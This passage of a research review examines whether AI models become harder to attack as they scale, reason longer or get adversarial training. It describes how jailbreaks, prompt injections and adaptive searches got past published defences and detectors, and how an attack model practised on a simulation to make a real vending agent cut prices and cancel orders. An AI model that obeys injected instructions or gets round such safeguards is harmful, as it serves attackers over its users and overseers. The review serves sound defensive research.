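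Tseng and colleagues see some grounds for hope. Defending against a known attack took little compute; in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. If developers could find varied attacks with less compute, they could train against many more of them. Other training methods, such as playing against a population of different opponents, might also expose weaknesses that self-play misses.

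Language models show a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, which cut the success rates of two attacks that write readable jailbreaks from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of an attack that uses gradients to search for text to add to the prompt fell proportionally less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence was aimed mainly at readable prompts, so its protection carried over only partly to this other kind of attack. An attacker can also rerun the search against the deployed defence, as *AutoDojo* (2026) points out about detectors for prompt injection.

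*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between image classifiers' average robustness across kinds of attack and their robustness to the worst kind. An attacker can choose the worst kind, so the average overstates the protection.

### Which robustness scores rise with capability

The Go studies examine one game, whereas *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) looked for a general relationship between capability and robustness. It combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to maximise the differences between models. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet. The paper then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always did better on the safety test, and −100% means they always did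 worse.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions chosen because earlier models failed on them (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Language tasks with typing errors and rewording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search | −28.4% |
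| Gradient attacks on images (8/255) | −41.8% |

Robustness therefore rose with capability on some tests with "adversarial" in their names, but not on jailbreaks or gradient attacks. In the first three tests, a model fails mainly because it misunderstands a difficult input, and a more capable model misunderstands less. Typing errors and rewording seem to add little to this effect, since scores on the original language tasks already had a 61.7% correlation with capability. A jailbreak can succeed against a model that understands the request perfectly, so better understanding may not help.

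The negative correlations don't show that capability makes models easier to attack. With only 26 models, a correlation of −30% could easily arise by chance. The image models in the last row were all adversarially trained, which often improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy, and this could explain their negative correlation. Ren and colleagues note that robustness would start to rise with capability if developers widely adopted a defence that works better in more capable models.

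A successful attack on a more capable model may also do more damage. Ren and colleagues scored the models on how little they knew about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and more capable models tended to score lower, with correlations of −81% to −88% between score and capability. A capable model may make fewer mistakes for ordinary users but also give more useful answers to someone who gets past its refusals.

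### Where no one attacks

People who favour model enhancement can reply that many systems have no attackers. Hardly anyone has a reason to tamper with tissue slides or wildlife photographs, and errors in reading them come from new equipment, new places and rare cases. If broader pretraining raised a tumour detector's accuracy at a new hospital from 70% to 85%, it would halve the number of misread slides. A weakness that only a determined search could find would hardly matter in such settings. Ren and colleagues also accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents.

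This reply is convincing as long as nothing searches for the model's errors, but such a search can happen without a malicious person. Training a model on a reward model's scores is a search for the reward model's errors. A planning program that tries thousands of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result can exploit prediction errors in the same way. A developer who relies on average accuracy therefore has to check how other software will use the model, as well as who might attack it.

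Better generalisation can also help against attackers who can't search effectively. Suppose the model with 20 features returns only its answer, without a confidence score, and the operator blocks an account after 100 failed attempts. The attacker then has to guess, with about a 0.01% chance of finding the failing combination. With 23 features, the chance is an eighth of that, because it is proportional to the ordinary failure rate. Hiding confidence scores and limiting attempts therefore make better generalisation more useful against attackers.

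That protection is weaker if the attacker can practise on a similar public model. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program.

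## Does more computing power close the gap?

Letting KataGo examine ten million positions per move did not stop an attacker from winning most games. Elsewhere in AI, though, extra computing power has removed weaknesses that once looked permanent. Optimists about model enhancement expect failures under attack to fall towards zero too as developers build larger models, train them for longer and let them reason for longer. So far, the evidence that longer reasoning reduces these failures is much stronger than the evidence for larger models or longer training.

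### A forecast for adversarial training

The most detailed forecast for images comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the study that produced the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Its 238 training runs varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic training pictures and the quality of those pictures. The researchers then fitted a formula to the loss:

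$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, while $E$ stays however large both become. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, $A$ is 6.69, $B$ is 9.89 and $E$ is 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

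With unlimited parameters and pictures, the loss falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, so even infinite computing power would leave about one attacked picture in ten misclassified.

The synthetic pictures available in 2024 were imperfect, and with the best of them $E$ is about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeats. For a network of that size, the formula gives about 74%, close to the measured 73.7%. Making both the network and the training set ten times larger would take 100 times as much computing power and raise robust accuracy to about 78%. Another hundredfold increase in computing power would raise it to about 80%.

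Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. That is roughly 700 million times as many as the record network needed, and would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

A forecast that reaches so far beyond the data could easily be wrong. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them, and a better method would have a different curve. The researchers themselves beat the previous record by about one point with the same computing power, by training a network less than a third of the size on more pictures.

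Scale has also helped on larger photographs. A network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. This was more than ten points above earlier work, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

### What people see in the attacked pictures

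Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. To check this, three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the record network. On average they gave the original label to about 64% of them. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

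In some cases the attack had changed what the picture showed. One picture of a horse looked like a different animal afterwards, and people no longer called it a horse. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because too few of the raters, human and GPT-4, could still recognise the original subject. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

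This supports the optimists, because some of the answers counted as failures were reasonable. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The predicted ceiling of 90% may also be largely due to flaws in the test, in which case a network that reached it would be about as robust as a person.

But leaving out the invalid pictures also raises the human estimate, to 96.5%. People are about 17 points ahead of the network with or without those pictures, and the forecast that catching up by scale alone would take 10³⁰ operations still holds.

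The human figure is rough. It comes from three people who all worked on the project. The attacks also targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. So the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence.

### Larger models without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a much faster improvement with size. They tested 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and fitted a line to the share of correctly classified pictures that an attack made the model get wrong:

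$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate by 13.39 percentage points, so it falls from 34% at 100 million parameters to 21% at a billion. If this trend continued, the rate would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, which is not large for a language model.

But the attacks in this study were weak. They included random colour changes, blur and other corruptions, artistic renderings, and geometric patterns laid over the picture. Nobody searched for the change that would fool a particular model. The tests therefore mostly measure distribution shift, which ordinary progress is known to help with. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trend would hold for gradient-based attacks.

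More training data also seemed to help, by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase. But larger models usually train on more data, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, data accounted for only about half a point and size for 12.5. The choice of data may matter more than the amount. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, and two models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

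### Attackers can spend more too

Better defences do little good if attacks improve faster. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured both attacks and defences on open language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified text, for example by deciding whether an email was spam. The main attack was a white-box search for ten tokens to add to the text.

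Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

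Attackers got a steadier return on their computing power. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computing power spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $c$ and $a$ depend on the model and the task. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Ten times as much computing power raises the rate to about 6%, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 17%. A defence can lower $c$ or $a$, but as long as $a$ is above zero, more computing power keeps helping the attacker.

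Adversarial training did work. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and plotted this against the computing power that the developer had spent on adversarial training. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, a straight line of slope $s$ means

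$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\, C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}.$$

If the slope is 1, doubling the training doubles the attacker's cost. The slope was below 1 for every size of model tested.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope is 0.5 and $k$ is 1. After 100 units of training compute, the attacker needs 10 units to succeed 2% of the time. After 200 units, he needs about 14, so if he also doubles his compute, to 20, he will succeed more than 2% of the time. The developer would have to quadruple the training compute to double the compute the attacker needs.

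Larger models shifted the line in the developer's favour. Suppose attacking a larger model takes 150 units of compute after 1,000 units of training. The developer is using ten times as much compute as the 100 units in the first example, but the attacker needs fifteen times as much. The developer's position has improved even if the slope for each model is still 0.5. If this trend continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending, but that extrapolates beyond the models in the study.

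A developer also trains once to protect every input, whereas the attacker's compute here is used on a single input. On the spam task, an attack that used about a millionth of a model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as that one attack reduced the attack's success rate to under 10%. This is worthwhile for a developer who faces thousands of attackers, but less so where one successful attack would be a disaster.

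The balance is worse for the developer when the attack differs from those used in training. Training used attacks that added tokens at the end of the text. Larger models also learned to resist tokens inserted 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted tokens at the start. Methods that find attacks during training with less compute, such as changing activations instead of words, might improve the developer's position.

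### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its operator can let it write more of them. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the extra steps make attacks fail, using the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models without adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem. The prompt also contained a section that the model had been told to ignore, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, for instance, or give the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the section with many solved examples that all ended in the answer the attacker wanted.

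More examples made this attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one transcript, the model considered following the examples and answering 42, but concluded that they were in the section to be ignored and correctly multiplied 66 by 53. Longer reasoning also brought the success rate to zero in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read.

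These results are encouraging because the developer did not need to know the attacks in advance. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, while adversarial training often makes them worse. An operator can reserve the longest reasoning for the riskiest tasks.

There were important exceptions, though. Longer reasoning hardly helped when the rule itself was unclear. Another language model, given up to 25 attempts, could usually reword a harmful request so that the tested model answered it, even after long reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues point out that many of these answers may not have broken OpenAI's policies, since the information also had legitimate uses. As with the invalid pictures, the recorded number of failures may therefore be too high.

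Some attackers in the study could directly set the vectors that represent words inside the model, which users of a hosted model cannot do. Longer reasoning helped against these attackers in nearly all tasks, but they still succeeded almost every time when they could set enough vectors with no limit on their size.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A prompt designed to shorten it made o1-mini much easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Operators can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. At every setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have got stuck in unproductive loops in some of those cases, or the most effective attacks may take longer to reason about.

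More reasoning slowed people who attacked o1-preview by hand but did not stop them. Forty testers tried to make the model break rules on subjects such as self-harm and extremism, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts may deter a casual user, but someone willing to spend an afternoon can easily make 23.

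### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models and found that when the reasoning is visible, more of it can make a model less robust. They controlled its length by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding a word that prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

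Longer reasoning helped when only the final answers were scored. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret password rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same, which fits the results for o1.

When the researchers scored the reasoning instead, longer reasoning was worse. R1-Qwen-14B kept injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has a chance of at least $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

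$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at one in ten thousand, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password or dangerous instructions that appear in visible reasoning have leaked, even if the final answer leaves them out. But an injected instruction that appears in the reasoning usually does no harm if the model then ignores it, so the steep fall for R1-Qwen-14B overstates the practical danger.

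Hiding the reasoning does not completely remove the problem. Some models can call tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can take effect before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues also cite a public competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

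### Reasoning needs a readable input

Longer reasoning improved robustness much less for images than for text. McDonald and colleagues note that attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. These attacks were designed for other models, so they were not especially strong.

Their explanation is that a rule such as "ignore small distortions" is useful only if the model can still recognise what the input contains. If an attack has already made the model represent a beetle internally as something else, further reasoning starts from that error. They therefore propose that extra computing power at run time helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training creates that resemblance, so models that are already somewhat robust should gain the most.

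The test compared ordinary LLaVA with two more robust versions, FARE and Delta2-LLaVA. A white-box attacker altered a picture to make the model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt could include a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the picture if the two conflicted. Repeating the description up to five times was a crude way to use more computing power.

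At a very large budget of 64/255, the attacker needed an average of 6.2 search steps against ordinary LLaVA without the description and 7.4 with five copies of it. The average rose from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. At a smaller budget of 16/255, which kept the pictures closer to those in FARE's training, FARE's average rose more, from 18.8 to 27.2. Both results fit the hypothesis, although the experiment tested repeating a sentence, which is not the same as reasoning.

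A second experiment did use reasoning. The models classified 200 pictures, with and without an instruction to work step by step. The attacked versions were again designed to fool other models.

| Model | Clean pictures, direct answer | Clean pictures, step by step | Attacked pictures, direct answer | Attacked pictures, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
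| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the robust models as much on attacked pictures as on clean ones, but it helped ordinary LLaVA only about half as much on attacked pictures. LLaVA gained 13 correct answers on attacked pictures and Delta2-LLaVA gained 22, but with only 200 pictures, chance could produce that difference.

Two much larger models without adversarial training also gained little. Reasoning raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's accuracy on attacked pictures from 27.0% to 27.5%, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's from 13.0% to 18.0%. A third model, trained to reason at length, gained substantially from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the researchers retrained its image encoder with the FARE method. For attacks on images, longer reasoning seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

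### Size and reasoning in newer models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open language models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, released from 2023 to 2025. It ranked them by how often attacks produced unsafe text, using the most successful of several attacks on each of five test sets. Unsafe text counted whether it appeared in the model's reasoning or its answer.

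Size again mattered less than other factors. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, ahead of the 120-billion-parameter version in the same family. The three safest models all reason before they answer, and they ranked highest even though the scoring gave them more text in which to fail. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect and abandon an unsafe answer it has begun.

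The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between the models, such as how much safety training each developer did. Gemma-3-27B, which does not reason in this way, was among the five safest. DeepSeek taught Llama and Qwen models to reason by training them on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the resulting models were consistently less safe than the ones they started from. Teaching a model to reason can therefore weaken its defences if the developer does not also train it for safety.

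## Do reported gains survive attackers who adapt?

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack, so a low rate can mean that the model is robust or that the test was weak. When researchers have re-tested published defences with attacks tailored to them, they have usually found that the original tests were weak.

### Defences that hid the gradient

The problem first became clear with images. Suppose the developer of the linear cat-and-dog classifier rounds each of the 3,072 colour values to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the classifier uses it. A tiny change to a value now almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction in which to change the picture. The attack fails, and the developer reports that robust accuracy is as high as clean accuracy.

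But the classifier is as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then move every value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. If the values are spread evenly between multiples, about 63% of them move by 0.05 to the next multiple, and the rest don't change. The average move is 0.63 × 0.05, or about 0.031, which is the same as without rounding. The score still falls by about 0.96, so the classifier labels a cat that had a score of 0.5 as a dog.

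Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this failure in 2018, calling it *obfuscated gradients*. Talluri recounts that they broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested later defences in 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that simple variants of known attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences.

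Also in 2020, Croce and Hein made strong tests much easier to run with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. It needs no tuning for each defence. When they ran it on more than 50 defended models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 points.

A standard set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models, and a finding that even TRADES can hide gradients under some training settings. *Diffusion purification*, another defence, cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it. It looked robust until researchers computed its gradients correctly and took enough samples of its random steps.

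### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that researchers neglected these lessons when they turned to language models. Most tested defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack that used little computing power and was not designed for the defence being tested.

The study re-tested twelve defences using four families of attack. Each family repeatedly generates attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising attacks to generate more.

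- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's internals to choose which words to change. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks. It gets five tries per session, sees the response and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions for each target.
- *Search* has a language model revise earlier attacks. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, and the search may query the defended system up to 800 times.
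- *Human attackers* write and revise attacks themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The grades guide the search as a confidence score would, by showing which attempts came close.

Seven of the defences are built around an existing model, and the study tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The first column of figures is for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

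| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
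| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but failed against most adaptive ones. PIGuard did best against search-based attacks, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Many successful injections looked like routine office text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block harmless documents.

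The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive search raised it to 96%. Circuit breakers, which redirect the internal states behind harmful answers, cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B to 3.8% in their developers' tests, but attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests tested. These attacks also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart.

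RPO adds defensive text, found by automatic search, to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack still succeeded 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret test task and flags any input that disrupts that task. The attacker bypassed this check every time and made the protected model do a task its user had not set, with over 80% accuracy.

Some defences did make attacks slower. Successful searches took a median of 14 queries against plain Llama-3.3-70B and 37 against Meta SecAlign. That is a real gain, but an attacker can make 37 queries in minutes.

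The results also depended on the model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the model secure. Adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Spotlighting cut this to 47%, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### People and automated search

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes for getting agents to carry out an attacker's task. Participants could watch an agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text and try again. They eventually succeeded at all 40 challenges.

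The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario but the search had only one run at it. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

Participants eventually beat every challenge, but most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of submissions worked. The success rate per submission depends partly on who takes part and how hard they try. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This gap is more likely to reflect differences between the attempts than harm from the defence.

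Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model that was tested against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public competition. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. A test that relies only on human attackers may therefore now miss many weaknesses, as automated tests did in 2025.

### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

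Nasr and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model against attacks. The developer can train it on a fixed set of attacks collected in advance, or keep searching for new attacks on the current version of the model and train on those.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is of the second kind, and its gains have lasted against the changes it was designed to cover. The TRADES network lost only 3.5 points of robust accuracy when RobustBench tested it with stronger attacks, whereas many of the twelve language-model defences lost almost all their robustness. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in it.

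Circuit breakers fit this account loosely, because the method trains the model on a fixed set of harmful answers rather than a fixed set of attacks. An attacker could still find inputs that got past them, with a 100% success rate.

OpenAI has applied such a loop to language models on a large scale. It trained GPT-Red together with a varied group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for each successful attack and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce injections for training GPT-5.6.

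The most capable version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in scenarios held out of training. An early GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10%. OpenAI also reports no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in needless refusals.

These figures come from the attacker that helped train the model. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reports that on a benchmark of injections that people wrote for a competition, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible because the tests use different kinds of injection, but they suggest that much of what GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red did not carry over to attacks from another source.

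### What the study leaves open, and how developers reply

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, whatever resources that took. Some attackers knew exactly how the defence worked, and the search against detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. The researchers argue that a defence isn't secure in the way encryption is if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of chips for a day.

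An operator who only wants to deter casual attackers may reasonably accept a defence that adaptive attackers can beat. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one part of a larger defence. The attack success rates they report should not be used to rank the twelve defences, since many were measured on different tests. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some, such as GPT-5 Mini, are smaller versions built for speed and low price.

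Adapting an attack does not always take special skill. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

The study left out CaMeL and similar designs that plan before they read untrusted data. In most of the scenarios, the attack would have been certain to fail against them because the injected text could not affect the plan. The results therefore count against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but provide little evidence about designs that limit what an attack can do. Based on this study and an earlier one, in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences more than half the time, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) favours signals that an attacker cannot easily change, such as a record of where a text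 came from.

Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, accepts that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. But it argues that adaptive tests exaggerate the danger in practice, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

That reply is stronger for a bank's private assistant than for a coding agent that anyone can buy and experiment with. OpenAI also showed that practising on a copy can be enough to attack the real system. It gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on the simulation, then used them to get the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

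### Deployed models in 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong injection attacks succeeded against Anthropic's model at the end of 2025. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when attackers had ten tries, and 63% of the time when they had a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from the average success rate of a single attempt can overstate what a persistent attacker achieves.

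Newer models do much better on attacks that people have already found. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, was 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. But these attacks were not designed for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because they tend to do worse against attacks tailored to them.

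The same system card shows how much a better attacker can change the result. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tries to inject instructions into 40 coding tasks, 200 times each. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The *probes* in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks material for injections before the model acts on it.

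| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The models are the same in both attack columns, so Opus 5's jump from 2.68% to 90.93% is due entirely to the stronger attacker. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one. Even with probes in place, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 tasks against every model. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantage unrealistic because the attacker trained on the 40 test tasks.

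Part of the failure comes from another safeguard. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test were passed on this way, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The model therefore seems much more robust than the product, though an attacker who trained directly against Fable 5.1 might find weaknesses that this one missed. Opus 5 and Fable 5 did fail on requests they handled themselves.

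Results were better outside coding. When agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. The browser attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the new one.

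Jailbreak tests by outsiders show a similar split between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that were revised after each attempt. In an earlier version from June, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest adaptive search got past Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. That figure may be somewhat high, because the June version counted a success if two of three AI judges agreed, while the later version requires four of five.

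OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests on Astra and also used its newest automated attackers. The reruns show whether old weaknesses have returned, but only the automated attackers can find new ones.

Companies' results are still hard to compare because they come from different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent use and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connected apps, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Academic testing has gaps as well. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that one earlier evaluation of a web-agent defence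 used only a fixed instruction aimed at the defence, and that another considered no tailored attacks.

Ordinary software has held up better than the model where an operator can state exactly what must not happen. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret when protected only by their default safety settings. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easy to write for a known password but not for dangerous advice.

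## Do the impossibility theorems settle the question?

Adaptive attackers have beaten almost every defence that relies on a model to recognise an attack. Several researchers have tried to prove that they always will. Most of their theorems are correct, but none shows that improving a model is pointless.

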